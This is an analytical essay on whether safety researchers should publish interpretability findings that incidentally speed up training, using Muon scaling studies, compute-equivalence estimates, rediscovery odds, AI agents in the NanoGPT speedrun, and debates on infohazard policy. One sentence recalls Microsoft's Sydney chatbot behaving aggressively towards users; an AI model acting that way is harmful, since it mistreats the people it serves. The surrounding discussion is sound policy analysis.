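*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried Muon on larger models, the gains at first shrank. A model with 800 million parameters learned faster early on with the original Muon than with AdamW, but some parameters kept growing until they were large enough that they could hurt the model. Liu and colleagues made two changes, which both fit in one line of algebra. They added ordinary weight decay to fix the growth, and they rescaled the updates because Muon made smaller adjustments to larger matrices.

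With the fixes in place, they trained models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that Muon needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's compute, a gain of about 1.9. They had tuned the settings for AdamW and reused them for Muon, so unequal tuning is unlikely to have favoured Muon. Their fitted curves are $2.506\,C^{-0.052}$ for Muon and $2.608\,C^{-0.054}$ for AdamW, with no separate *E*. Muon has the better constant and a slightly worse exponent. If the curves are taken literally, each tenfold increase in compute lowers Muon's gain by about 8 per cent, so 1.9 would become roughly 1.35 after four such increases. But the exponents come from only five model sizes, and a difference of 0.002 could easily be an accident of the fit.

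Liu and colleagues then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. For comparison, they trained a copy with AdamW for the first 1.2 trillion. At that point, the Muon version scored higher on a programming test (37.2 against 29.3) and slightly higher on MMLU (60.4 against 60.2), but lower on a set of hard reasoning tasks (43.2 against 45.3). The learning rate was still high, so this is the kind of mid-training comparison that Wen and colleagues distrust.

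Moonshot then used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another large mixture-of-experts model trained mainly with Muon, although its developers still used AdamW for some parameters and had to limit attention scores that grew too large under Muon.

Adopting an optimiser doesn't show how much compute it saves, and the measured estimates disagree.

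| Comparison of Muon with AdamW | Model size | Muon's compute gain |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | about 1.9 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.13 to 1.2 billion | 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu, Chen and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 throughout |

The last row comes from *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a direct reply to Wen and colleagues. It argues that the decline came from the settings used on the larger models. Tuning a large model thoroughly takes too much compute, so researchers find good settings on small models and use a rule to adapt them to large ones. Qiu, Chen and colleagues derived a separate rule for each optimiser. The learning rate changes with a matrix's dimensions so that each step alters a layer's output by about the same amount at any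 width, and weight decay is inversely proportional to the width. Muon's gain stayed near 1.4 under this approach, but fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters when they used a rule that works well for AdamW.

Small mistakes in the settings matter this much because scaling exponents are small. Qiu, Chen and colleagues point out that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2 per cent change in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent change in compute. If slightly wrong settings raise a large model's loss by 1 per cent, they can erase a 20 per cent gain in compute efficiency.

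Their explanation is plausible. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a full search only for AdamW, and a small error in Muon's settings would have made its gain appear to shrink. Qiu, Chen and colleagues checked their larger models' settings for every optimiser by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and found no improvement. But neither study went beyond 1.4 billion parameters or counted the extra computation Muon requires at each step.

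That extra work seems modest at large scale. When NVIDIA measured training speed on Kimi K2 with 256 of its GPUs, each GPU performed 1,051 trillion useful operations per second with AdamW and 1,029 trillion with Muon, so a step took about 2 per cent longer. On a model with 30 billion parameters the difference was about 4 per cent. Even a gain of 1.1 would more than offset either slowdown. *Dion3* (2026) cautions that Moonshot was partly lucky, because Kimi K2 consists mostly of small matrices, which need little computation under Muon, and the software of the time happened to store them in a convenient way. For a model built from much larger matrices, such as Llama 3 405B, *Dion* (2025) reports a theoretical overhead of only 0.5 per cent, but explains that existing programs can't achieve it because they repeat much of the calculation on many GPUs.

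*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW at a much larger scale, on mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, using up to about 5 × 10²² operations. Muon matched or beat AdamW on standard benchmarks, and its advantage grew when each training step processed more text. The largest compute budget was about eight times what a conventional 7-billion-parameter model would need at 20 tokens per parameter, the point at which Wen and colleagues expected Muon to fall behind. The models are too different for a strict test of that prediction, but it now looks too pessimistic. Some of Muon's gain clearly persists at larger scale, but whether the gain is a factor of 1.1 or 1.4 at the largest sizes is still unknown.

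Some researchers also claim that Muon improves the exponent, which would make its gain grow with scale. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports a steeper curve for Muon than for SGD on language models with about 100 million parameters. SGD is a simpler optimiser that few developers would use for a language model, so the result has little bearing on what someone gains by switching from AdamW.

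Other speedrun changes have also been used on larger models, in Karpathy's nanochat. Willison quotes Karpathy's figures from January 2026, when training a model that beats the original GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests took 3.04 hours and about $73, compared with a week and about $43,000 in 2019. That GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times as many as the speedrun model, and the tests measure more than the loss that speedrunners optimise. But much of the 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware and better training text, and Karpathy doesn't say how much the speedrun changes contributed.

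### What a positive result at 124 million parameters supports

If the hypothetical researcher has tested carefully, she can conclude that the shift saves about 5 per cent for models of this size, trained on this much text. The speedrun analysis and the optimiser studies suggest that real gains often persist, at least partly, in models with one or two billion parameters. She can conclude very little about the largest models, where the gain could easily stay near 5 per cent, shrink or disappear. It is less likely to grow, because the known examples of growing gains are big changes in how people design or scale models.

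She would also have learned little from a negative result. In *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026), an optimiser called MONA did clearly worse than Muon on GPT-2-sized models, with an average loss of 3.221 against 3.198 over three seeds. At 600 million parameters it was slightly ahead, at 2.7824 against 2.7859. The larger comparison used a single seed and a different architecture, so the reversal may be due to chance. Gundlach and colleagues raise the more general possibility that an algorithm could make small models worse and large ones better, which small experiments would miss.

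The shift saves the model from having to build previous-token heads, which gives her some further clues about whether the gain will hold in larger models. GPT-2's smallest version has 144 attention heads, so if the shift frees four of them, it frees almost 3 per cent. GPT-3 has 9,216. If it also needs only four previous-token heads, the shift frees 0.04 per cent, and the gain should nearly disappear. If larger models form proportionally more of these heads, the gain could hold. She can find out which is closer to the truth by counting previous-token heads in published models of several sizes, which is ordinary interpretability research and requires no training.

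The shift might also help only at the beginning of training, by letting induction heads form earlier. It would then save about 500 steps however long the run lasted. If the original model trained for 80,000 steps instead of 10,000, the gain would fall to 80,000 / 79,500, or 1.006. A shift that helped throughout would save about 4,000 steps and keep its gain of 1.05. Three long runs of each version would easily distinguish these cases. If the spread between seeds stays at 1 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 650 steps, and the two predictions are 3,500 steps apart. The six runs would use as much compute as 48 of her original ones. Since companies often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, this experiment would probably change her estimate more than any other that used the same compute.

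To learn how the gain depends on model size, she has to train models of a different size. The next table covers the case where she trains each version five times at a second size, again measures a gain of 1.05, and extends the trend to ten million times her original compute. The calculations assume that results vary by 1 per cent between seeds at every size and that the gain follows a scaling law.

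| Second model size | Cost of the ten runs, in small runs | 95 per cent range for the gain at 10 million times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 31 million | 0.6 | 0.94 to 1.18 |
| 350 million | 80 | 0.92 to 1.20 |
| 1.5 billion | about 1,500 | 1.00 to 1.10 |

The 350-million-parameter runs use more than a hundred times as much compute as the 31-million-parameter runs but narrow the range no further, because they are closer in compute to the size she has already tested. But very small models may learn differently, so their trend is less reliable. Runs at 1.5 billion parameters narrow the range most, and a gain of 1.00 there would be strong evidence that the shift in its present form is useless to large developers.

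She would have to retune both versions at that size, or scale each version's settings by a rule that suits it, because the dispute over Muon shows that a badly chosen learning rate or weight decay can make a gain seem to shrink. Most lone researchers can't afford to do this, but an AI company can do it routinely. The company might also restore a gain that really had shrunk, as Moonshot did when it added weight decay to Muon.

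## How much a published improvement speeds up AI development

The hypothetical researcher can't determine how her shift behaves in the largest models, but she can estimate how much sooner those models would arrive if she published it. A rough estimate is enough. The paper's value to other interpretability researchers probably outweighs a speedup of a few hours, but a speedup of several weeks would make the decision difficult.

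### Five factors

After she retuned the original model, the shift still had a compute gain of 1.021, before accounting for slower steps, which cancelled nearly all of the gain on her hardware. An AI company with specialists in GPU code might remove that slowdown, so 1.021 is the safer figure for her to start from when estimating harm.

To convert the gain into time, she compares it with the pace at which algorithms improve anyway. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor *r* every year, the field makes a gain of *g* in

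$$t = \frac{\ln g}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

The calculation uses logarithms because successive gains multiply. At a threefold improvement per year, a 2.1% gain equals ln(1.021) / ln(3) = 0.019 years of progress, or about 7 days. At a sixfold improvement per year, it equals about 4 days.

Publication would have that full effect only if the shift worked at scale and frontier developers lacked it, adopted it at once and would never have found it themselves. Suppose she puts the chance that the gain holds at scale at 30 per cent. If it does, she gives a 50 per cent chance that frontier developers lack it, and a 60 per cent chance that those who lack it would notice her paper and adopt the change. The expected effect is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 6.9 days, or about 15 hours. At sixfold progress it is 9 hours.

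She should be careful with the 50 per cent. Companies that train large models are more likely to have found a change that works in large models than one that doesn't, so if the shift works at scale, they are more likely to know about it already.

The effect of publishing also depends on how soon someone else would find the shift. If a company would find it in 18 months anyway, any model it trains after that has the shift whether or not she publishes. Suppose rediscovery takes two years on average and is equally likely at any time until it happens. The chance that nobody has found the shift is then 61 per cent after one year and 22 per cent after three. If she is worried about a system three years away, the 15 hours shrink to about 3.

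Some of the head start would last, though, because companies that had the shift early would have run cheaper experiments in the meantime. Within those three years, publication would give them the shift about a year and a half early on average. If cutting the cost of experiments by 2.1 per cent speeds up research by half that percentage, which is probably generous, this adds about 13 hours and brings the total back to roughly 16 hours.

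### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a pooled estimate equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year and notes that sources disagree by an order of magnitude. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched an older model's capability with less compute. It found reductions between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year, but it had few data points and calls the method quite unreliable.

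| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time equivalent of a gain of 1.021 | Time equivalent of a gain of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 11 days | 177 days |
| 3 times | 7 days | 112 days |
| 6 times | 4 days | 69 days |
| 10 times | 3 days | 53 days |
| 60 times | 2 days | 30 days |

The faster the field improves without her, the less her contribution matters. For the small gain, the disagreement is only between 2 days and 11 days, before the discounts.

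Growth in computing power lowers the upper end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, bigger training runs alone would make up for a missing 2.1 per cent in under 5 days. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the combined growth is fifteenfold, and the 2.1 per cent brings a given level of capability forward by 2.8 days instead of 7. The 15 hours above are therefore more likely too high than too low, provided her probabilities are reasonable.

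### What could break the estimate

The calculation assumes that algorithmic progress has the same rate for everyone. Researchers usually infer that rate from the growth in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this with how economists infer productivity, and warns that it goes wrong when better algorithms help mainly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, or about 1.35 times a year. At that pace the shift would be worth 25 days. Such runs are less than a hundredth the size of the researcher's, but a developer with modest computers may also have seen slower progress than the headline rates imply.

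The shift might also add nothing to a model whose layers already mix neighbouring tokens, even if its developers have never heard of the shift. A company can therefore lack the shift only partly, and 50 per cent is too high for companies with such designs.

The pace of AI development could also change. Tadepalli models AI systems that take over more and more AI research, and asks when progress would keep accelerating without additional compute or staff. This happens in 49 per cent of his simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. If progress accelerated this way, an early gain would not necessarily save more calendar time, because the field could make the same gain now in only a few days. But a head start of a few days would amount to far more progress once development had sped up.

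### Why a gain of 1.4 is different

Before discounting, a 40 per cent gain is worth about 112 days at threefold annual progress and 69 days at sixfold. With the same probabilities as before, the expected effect is 10 or 6 days respectively, about sixteen times that of the shift. A company is also more likely to notice a gain this large, because it shows up in a handful of runs. If the chance of adoption rises from 60 to 90 per cent as a result, one such finding has the same expected effect as 24 findings like hers.

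If one published improvement in 25 were that large, it would account for half of the total effect. Some historical evidence supports such an uneven distribution. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. But METR found that contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut training time by 57 per cent between early 2025 and April 2026 through many small changes, none of which contributed more than 8 per cent.

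Muon is the closest real example of a large gain from a small experiment. If it is 1.1 to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at scale, it was worth 32 to 112 days of algorithmic progress, assuming efficiency triples each year. But its inventors were trying to speed up training. None of the documented accidents in interpretability research produced a gain close to that size, so a researcher who thinks she has found a 1.4-fold gain should first suspect that her baseline is weak. If the gain survives testing, she has far more reason to hesitate before publishing than someone with a 1.02-fold gain.

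### Greenblatt's comparison of numbers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used a different method, comparing headcounts, to argue that safety researchers have little effect on capabilities. He was answering Leake's claim that their ideas need only be reasonably good, not unusually good, for withholding them to help. Greenblatt wrote that more than ten times as many people were directly trying to build more capable AI as were trying to make it safe. By his reckoning, if all the safety researchers switched to capabilities work and were just as good at it, they would speed it up by less than 10 per cent. He compared this with a case in which they stopped publishing and safety research slowed by half as a result.

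Accidental help must be far below his 10 per cent ceiling. If safety researchers advance capabilities by accident a tenth as much as they could on purpose, publishing nothing would slow AI development by less than 1 per cent, or under four days a year.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives a much higher ratio, about 300 to 1, by comparing all machine learning and AI researchers with the few who work on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work). Many in the larger group have nothing to do with frontier models. But the essay also counts about 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of roughly 400 at the company, so Greenblatt's ratio was hardly an exaggeration.

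His 50 per cent figure is an assumption, and it fits Leake's proposal of near-total silence better than it fits the researcher's choice. If she publishes everything except three lines of code, her colleagues lose much less than half of their progress. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against general secrecy than against withholding one tested recipe.

Another participant objected that Greenblatt's simple models of this kind seemed to discard information people already had. The objection has some force here, because a researcher who has measured a gain of 1.4 knows something about her own finding that she couldn't learn from the average safety researcher's effect. Greenblatt agreed that safety researchers could bring powerful AI much closer if their research produced advances that nobody else would have made and that were far more effective than those of people aiming directly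 at profit and capability, but he doubted that this happens. He found it more plausible that people who care about safety had sped up AI development by doing capabilities research directly.

### RLHF as a disputed precedent

Greenblatt's comment prompted the claim that RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings, had helped capabilities disproportionately. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that we should expect safety research to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities. Safety researchers are few, they aren't trying to speed things up, and extra people add less when many already work on the same problem.

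Christiano thought RLHF had so far mattered little to companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. In a later footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who sped up AI the most, but not the top 10. He estimated that it sped AI up by a few tenths of a per cent over those years, perhaps bringing powerful AI a few days closer.

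Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was surprised to read this just after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano answered that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that the public hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect.

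Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. In the comments on Christiano's post, Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that and guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and so have perhaps three to five times the effect, which would be three to ten weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

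There was little evidence of how much RLHF itself contributed. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 with supervised training and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data. Habryka later cited Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023, as a sign of what happens without RLHF. He called Sydney economically unviable, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

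They also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano thought someone probably would have, since the team he believed had built ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done this or something equally good. A commenter replied that in that case his work had done no good either. Christiano answered that most science mainly makes things happen sooner. The likelihood that others would soon have done the same work therefore reduces both its benefits and its harms. If others would soon have found the researcher's shift, they might also soon have worked out what previous-token heads are for, in which case her paper's value to safety is also mostly that it came earlier.

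If RLHF did speed up AI, it did so by making a product that people wanted and investors noticed. The five-factor estimate leaves out this effect, but the omission hardly matters for the shift, because a 2 per cent saving in training won't lead anyone to invest in AI. The RLHF example is more relevant to interpretability methods that would make models noticeably more reliable and so easier to sell.

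Christiano also doubts that a day of delay now gives a full day's benefit. If people hold back progress now, he expects faster and more abrupt growth later, and he thinks most useful safety work will happen when systems are close to being dangerous. He believes these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF. One commenter replied that it would be better if everyone agreed not to rush at that later stage, but one person withholding a result can't bring about such an agreement.

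### Many small effects

Leake's view that direction matters more than size looks stronger when many researchers publish small gains. If each finding like the shift brought dangerous systems 15 hours closer, six would bring them almost four days closer, or about 1 per cent of a year. Sixty such findings in a year would bring them closer by about 10 per cent of a year.

The total would be smaller in practice, because improvements overlap. Sixty a year would also be a lot, since only a handful with any link to interpretability have been publicly documented over several years. A norm of withholding might still be worthwhile if it had almost no downside, but the small delays it causes also add up, for example if leaving an experiment out of each of sixty papers slows each paper's readers by a day.

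### Where the speedrun's ideas came from

The chance of rediscovery depends on where such ideas come from. METR sorted the speedrun's first 77 records by origin, with the help of an AI coding tool. Contestants had imported some ideas directly from papers or software libraries, adapted others substantially, and invented the rest during the contest. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. Because these factors multiply, the invented ideas account for only about 14 per cent of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale.

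People seem to make much of their progress by using what others have published, which favours caution about publishing. METR estimated that an invented change takes roughly eight times as much effort per 1 per cent of speedup as an imported one. By publishing, the researcher would let others import the improvement instead of having to invent it. The effort estimate is shaky because it relies on an AI model's guesses, from reading the code, of the hours involved.

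But the contest started well behind the research frontier, so its early records came largely from catching up. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, whereas a third of the later ones were inventions. Inventing something also took a modest amount of labour. At METR's rough figure of 16 hours per 1 per cent of improvement, a contestant could find some other improvement worth 2.1 per cent in about 34 hours. A company would need far more resources to prove that it works in a large model, but it would have to do the same for the researcher's shift.

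One of the contest's most prolific contributors told METR that he rarely reads papers. He mostly looks through a trained model's weights and its test text for anomalies, such as a weight that has gone to zero, and then forms a hypothesis about them. Withholding papers would do little to stop someone who works this way.

Different people developed the shift's real counterparts, smeared keys and the smear module, three years apart, and Alibaba had a gate similar to the speedrun's attention gate within a year. If the hypothetical researcher searched the speedrun's records, she would find the smear module in an afternoon and could put the chance that frontier developers lack her idea at almost zero. That search would improve her estimate more than another month of training runs would.

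### AI agents that look for improvements

In its May 2026 experiment, Prime Intellect had two AI agents look for better optimisers in the speedrun contest that counts training steps. Over two weeks, the agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU hours. Their best recipe reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record.

The two agents did this largely by combining and tuning ideas that were already published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. One agent's winning recipe relied on a variant of Muon from a public code repository, which it found only because its operators had restarted it and it looked at the latest contributions. People also stepped in around 100 times, mostly to check on the work.

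A later round did better against a tougher human record. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists 153 runs. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps against the human record of 2,600, closing 82 per cent of the gap between the baseline and that record. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, came third with 2,930, so people without access to the best private models can also do this kind of search.

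METR's agents found it harder to make progress in the contest that measures training time. The two best agents started from a record set in March 2026, could spend up to $10,000 on each run, and found improvements of about 1.5 and 1 per cent, both smaller than 2.1 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of their ideas, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

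Automated search reduces the benefit of withholding a small change such as the shift. If the average time to rediscovery falls from two years to six months, the chance that nobody has found the shift after a year falls from 61 per cent to 14 per cent. By staying silent, the researcher would give up her best experiment to delay others by a few months.

Agents also make it easier to exploit whatever the researcher does publish. Gao's point about untested ideas depends on people being too busy to try most of them. An agent that reads new papers and starts a training run the same evening would remove that limit, making the researcher's passing remark that the shifted model learned faster more useful to a company than it was in 2024.

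Withholding an unusual idea with a large gain may have become more valuable, because agents could spread it quickly once it was published but might not find it themselves. The evidence for this is mainly one experiment with models from the spring of 2026. Newer models are much better at searching for improvements, so this may not last.

### Leading developers and followers

The estimate so far covers the leading companies, because they determine when the first dangerous system could arrive. They are also the most likely to have the shift already. Smaller companies and open-weight developers have fewer people to look for such changes and depend more on published work.

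*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers what happens when leading companies keep their improvements secret. Followers then improve more slowly, which makes it harder for cheaper models to catch up, though they still do in the long run if some progress is shared. Publishing the shift would add to what is shared and help followers relative to any leader that already had it.

Suppose a follower trains models much closer in size to the researcher's, so the gain has a 60 per cent chance of holding. The follower has a 90 per cent chance of lacking the shift and a 60 per cent chance of noticing and adopting the change. The expected effect is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 6.9 days, or about 2.2 days, more than three times the effect on the leaders. This would slightly shorten the time until more developers have a dangerous system, but it would not bring the first one forward by 2.2 days, because the follower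 doesn't build it. Leaders who see followers catching up may also spend less time on safety.

Most known adopters of Muon are such open-weight developers. Besides Kimi K2, METR lists GLM-4.5 among the models trained with it. It is not publicly known whether the leading American companies use Muon, or whether they had something better before its inventors published it.

Reducing the compute needed for training also makes it harder for governments to monitor AI development by tracking large training runs. *The Closing Window* points out that governments would have to keep lowering their threshold as algorithms improve, and that developers might eventually train dangerous models on computers too small for anyone to monitor. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency would let a developer do a run that used to need almost 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations without reaching it. A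 1.021-fold gain would hardly matter, because regulators can't estimate the dangerous amount of compute to within 2 per cent.

University groups and independent safety researchers are followers too. A 1.4-fold gain would let a group that could afford ten training runs do fourteen, and some of the extra runs might be experiments that safety research lacks.

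## Withholding, limited sharing and review before publication

The hypothetical researcher has options between publishing everything and saying nothing. She can decide who hears about the shift, who hears what she learned from it about previous-token heads, and when. Safety researchers have debated such arrangements for years, and a few organisations have written rules for them.

### Eight options, from silence to promotion

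| Option | Who learns what | What safety research loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell no one | Only she knows | The experiment on the heads and any criticism of it | Someone else finds the shift |
| Tell her research group | Close colleagues know everything | Outside criticism and reuse | A colleague talks or changes jobs |
| Tell a trusted network | Chosen researchers at several organisations know everything | Contributions from newcomers and strangers | Leaks become likely as the network grows |
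| Tell one developer privately | One company knows about the shift | Almost everything, unless the company publishes | The company uses the shift |
| Publish the finding without the training result | Everyone learns about the heads | Possibly her best experiment | Readers work out the rest |
| Publish after a delay | Everyone learns everything, later | The months in between | Someone else publishes first |
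| Publish in full | Anyone who reads the paper learns everything | Nothing | She can't take it back |
| Promote | People who would never have opened the paper hear of it | Nothing | Most of the new readers build models |

Withholding an apparent training improvement takes no effort, but if the researcher tells nobody, nobody can correct her mistakes. A colleague who asked how she had tuned the original model might show within an afternoon that the improvement isn't real. Without that check, she could keep a worthless result secret for years.

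If she tells her research group, she gets that criticism, but more people have to keep the secret. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the London AI alignment start-up Conjecture, calculates the risk for a company of 30. If each person has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. It falls to 21 per cent if each person is 95 per cent reliable, and to 4 per cent at 90 per cent. A group of five has a 77 per cent chance if each person is 95 per cent reliable. A network of 150 has only a 22 per cent chance, even if each person is 99 per cent reliable.

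This arithmetic assumes that people slip independently and that any slip reveals the whole secret. The second assumption would be too pessimistic for a complicated system, but one sentence is enough to reveal the shift. Conjecture expected most leaks to be accidents. It asked employees to discuss secrets aloud instead of in writing where possible, and reminded them that a shared Google document keeps deleted text in its version history. It also advised them not to confide in romantic partners, because every colleague would then have to trust the partner too.

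Telling only one developer, even the one the researcher considers most careful, brings the first dangerous system closer by about as much as publication would if that company is among the leaders, and other safety researchers gain nothing. The company may not keep the secret for long either. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months went to three competitors: Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. People who leave still remember what they learned, and it is hard to enforce a contract that forbids them from reusing a three-line trick.

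She has two ways of publishing the finding without the training result. She could describe the shift but leave out its effect on speed, comparing the two models' circuits at equal loss without saying how many steps each model took. Anyone could then find the step counts by training both models, which takes little compute at 124 million parameters. Or she could leave out the shift as well, and support her account of the heads by disabling them in an ordinary model. This hides the shift much better but gives readers weaker evidence. The evaluation group ARC Evals, later METR, made a similar choice in 2023. It published a description of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but omitted the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built.

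A delay works only if nobody else finds the shift in the meantime. If rediscovery takes two years on average, the chance that someone finds it during a six-month delay is 22 per cent. If AI agents shorten the average to six months, the chance rises to 63 per cent, but her colleagues still wait the full six months.

Promotion differs from publication mainly in who reads the result. An interpretability paper with a dull title reaches mostly interpretability researchers, while a thread about the same result headed "three lines that make your transformer train faster" will reach mostly people trying to speed up training.

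### Differential publishing

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommend differential publishing, in which researchers show work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publish work with low potential widely. They list four outlets in order of effort and readership: a private document, a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a preprint and a conference paper. They think the two forums probably have a higher share of readers who care about alignment than any other public outlet. But a post can also spread beyond its usual audience. Neel Nanda's work on grokking spread widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

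Hobbhahn and Chan expect the risk to depend on the kind of project. They think that finding another circuit of a familiar type carries very little risk, and that probing, which trains a small classifier to detect whether a model represents some concept, also seems fairly safe. They worry most about basic insights into how networks work, since these can lead to new architectures and training methods. For example, they imagine that a breakthrough in understanding superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, could make models far easier to interpret and also reduce the compute transformers need tenfold.

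They think a few such findings will account for most of the benefit and harm of publishing, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm can't conclude that a major one will be harmless. They suspect that benefit and harm grow together, because a tool good enough to help with alignment would probably also help engineers. On this view, interpretability had done little for capabilities by 2023 because it wasn't yet very good.

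Their advice for a doubtful case is to ask someone more senior. This would work well for the shift, because an experienced colleague might know about the smear module from the speedrun and could tell the researcher that the shift was already public. It works less well for people outside established groups, who have fewer colleagues to ask.

They also asked several people for their opinions. One, who gave only the name Richard, thought it was clearly good to publish almost all interpretability work. He suspected that objections came mostly from a feeling that one must never contribute to harm, and less from an estimate of the effects.

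Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that choosing what to research matters more than choosing what to publish. If publishing a result would do harm, in his view, the researcher should usually have worked on something else. He wanted a large field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities, and considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for it. But he would be sad if people in the field gained status by making models better. He thought newcomers worry far too much, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental advance in capabilities.

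Nanda proposed asking, before publishing, whether the result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. If the hypothetical researcher publishes the shift alone, the answer is yes. If she includes it in her paper on the heads, it also helps people understand what the heads do, so the answer is no. His advice about choosing projects helps her less, because she chose a harmless project and found the shift anyway.

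Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, agreed that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. He wanted any risky work to be done by people who don't stand to profit from it. He also pointed out that most methods for making networks more interpretable make them perform worse, and thought publishing those methods was especially important. If the shift had simplified the circuits but slowed training, nobody would object to the paper.

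A respondent identified only as Lucius wanted researchers to prepare for secrecy before they needed it. He thought aligning AI would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand in C, without training it. He expected this level of understanding to bring very large capability gains. Organisations would then need a way to share dangerous results, and they wouldn't have time to set one up at the last moment. He suggested starting with vetting and confidentiality agreements, or at least agreements that rely on people's honour.

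Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-running alignment non-profit, said that if he could coordinate everyone, he would build a large interpretability community closed to the outside world. Its members would share everything with one another and promise not to use it to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. In an essay of his own, he was more tentative about what people should do now. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that closing the field would slow its growth. He expected the field to need more privacy once it began to succeed, and thought that people doing capabilities research directly should close their work first.

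Lucius and Soares are planning for discoveries much larger than a 2 per cent saving in compute. A closed network might be worth its drawbacks if it protected the knowledge needed to build a model by hand. Nobody would set one up to protect the shift, but people could use small findings like it to practise keeping secrets before anything important depended on secrecy.

### What secrecy costs

One of Soares's readers thought that people underestimate the downsides of secrecy because they picture interpretability as a theory that needs one great insight. A few trusted people could perhaps work out such an insight in private. But interpretability also produces software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain, fix documentation or add options. He compared this with the history of cars and of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. He imagined a world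 five years later in which capabilities were six months further ahead, but people who trained models could easily look inside them and routinely did. He preferred that to a world without the six-month advance in capabilities but also without such tools.

James Payor, an alignment researcher who took part in the same debate, thought people overestimate the benefits of publishing compared with sharing results in a small group. He admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits and was glad to have read it, but still thought publishing it had probably done harm. Another participant thought publishing had the obvious benefit of attracting good researchers to interpretability. Payor replied that the papers also attract people who want to build better architectures, and gave Hyena as an example. Like Leake, he thought broad attention usually helps capabilities more than safety. He preferred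 to recruit through workshops where the organisers choose whom to invite.

Payor also doubted that more understandable components lead to AI that is understandable as a whole. He argued that each time researchers understand networks better, someone uses the knowledge to build a larger or more complicated network that nobody understands.

He had developed his alternative less fully than his criticism. When asked how a small group could extend beyond one organisation, he said he mostly meant a single research group and had no better idea for independent researchers. He wondered about a version of LessWrong where authors choose their readers, who sign an agreement not to use the work for capabilities, but he couldn't picture it working.

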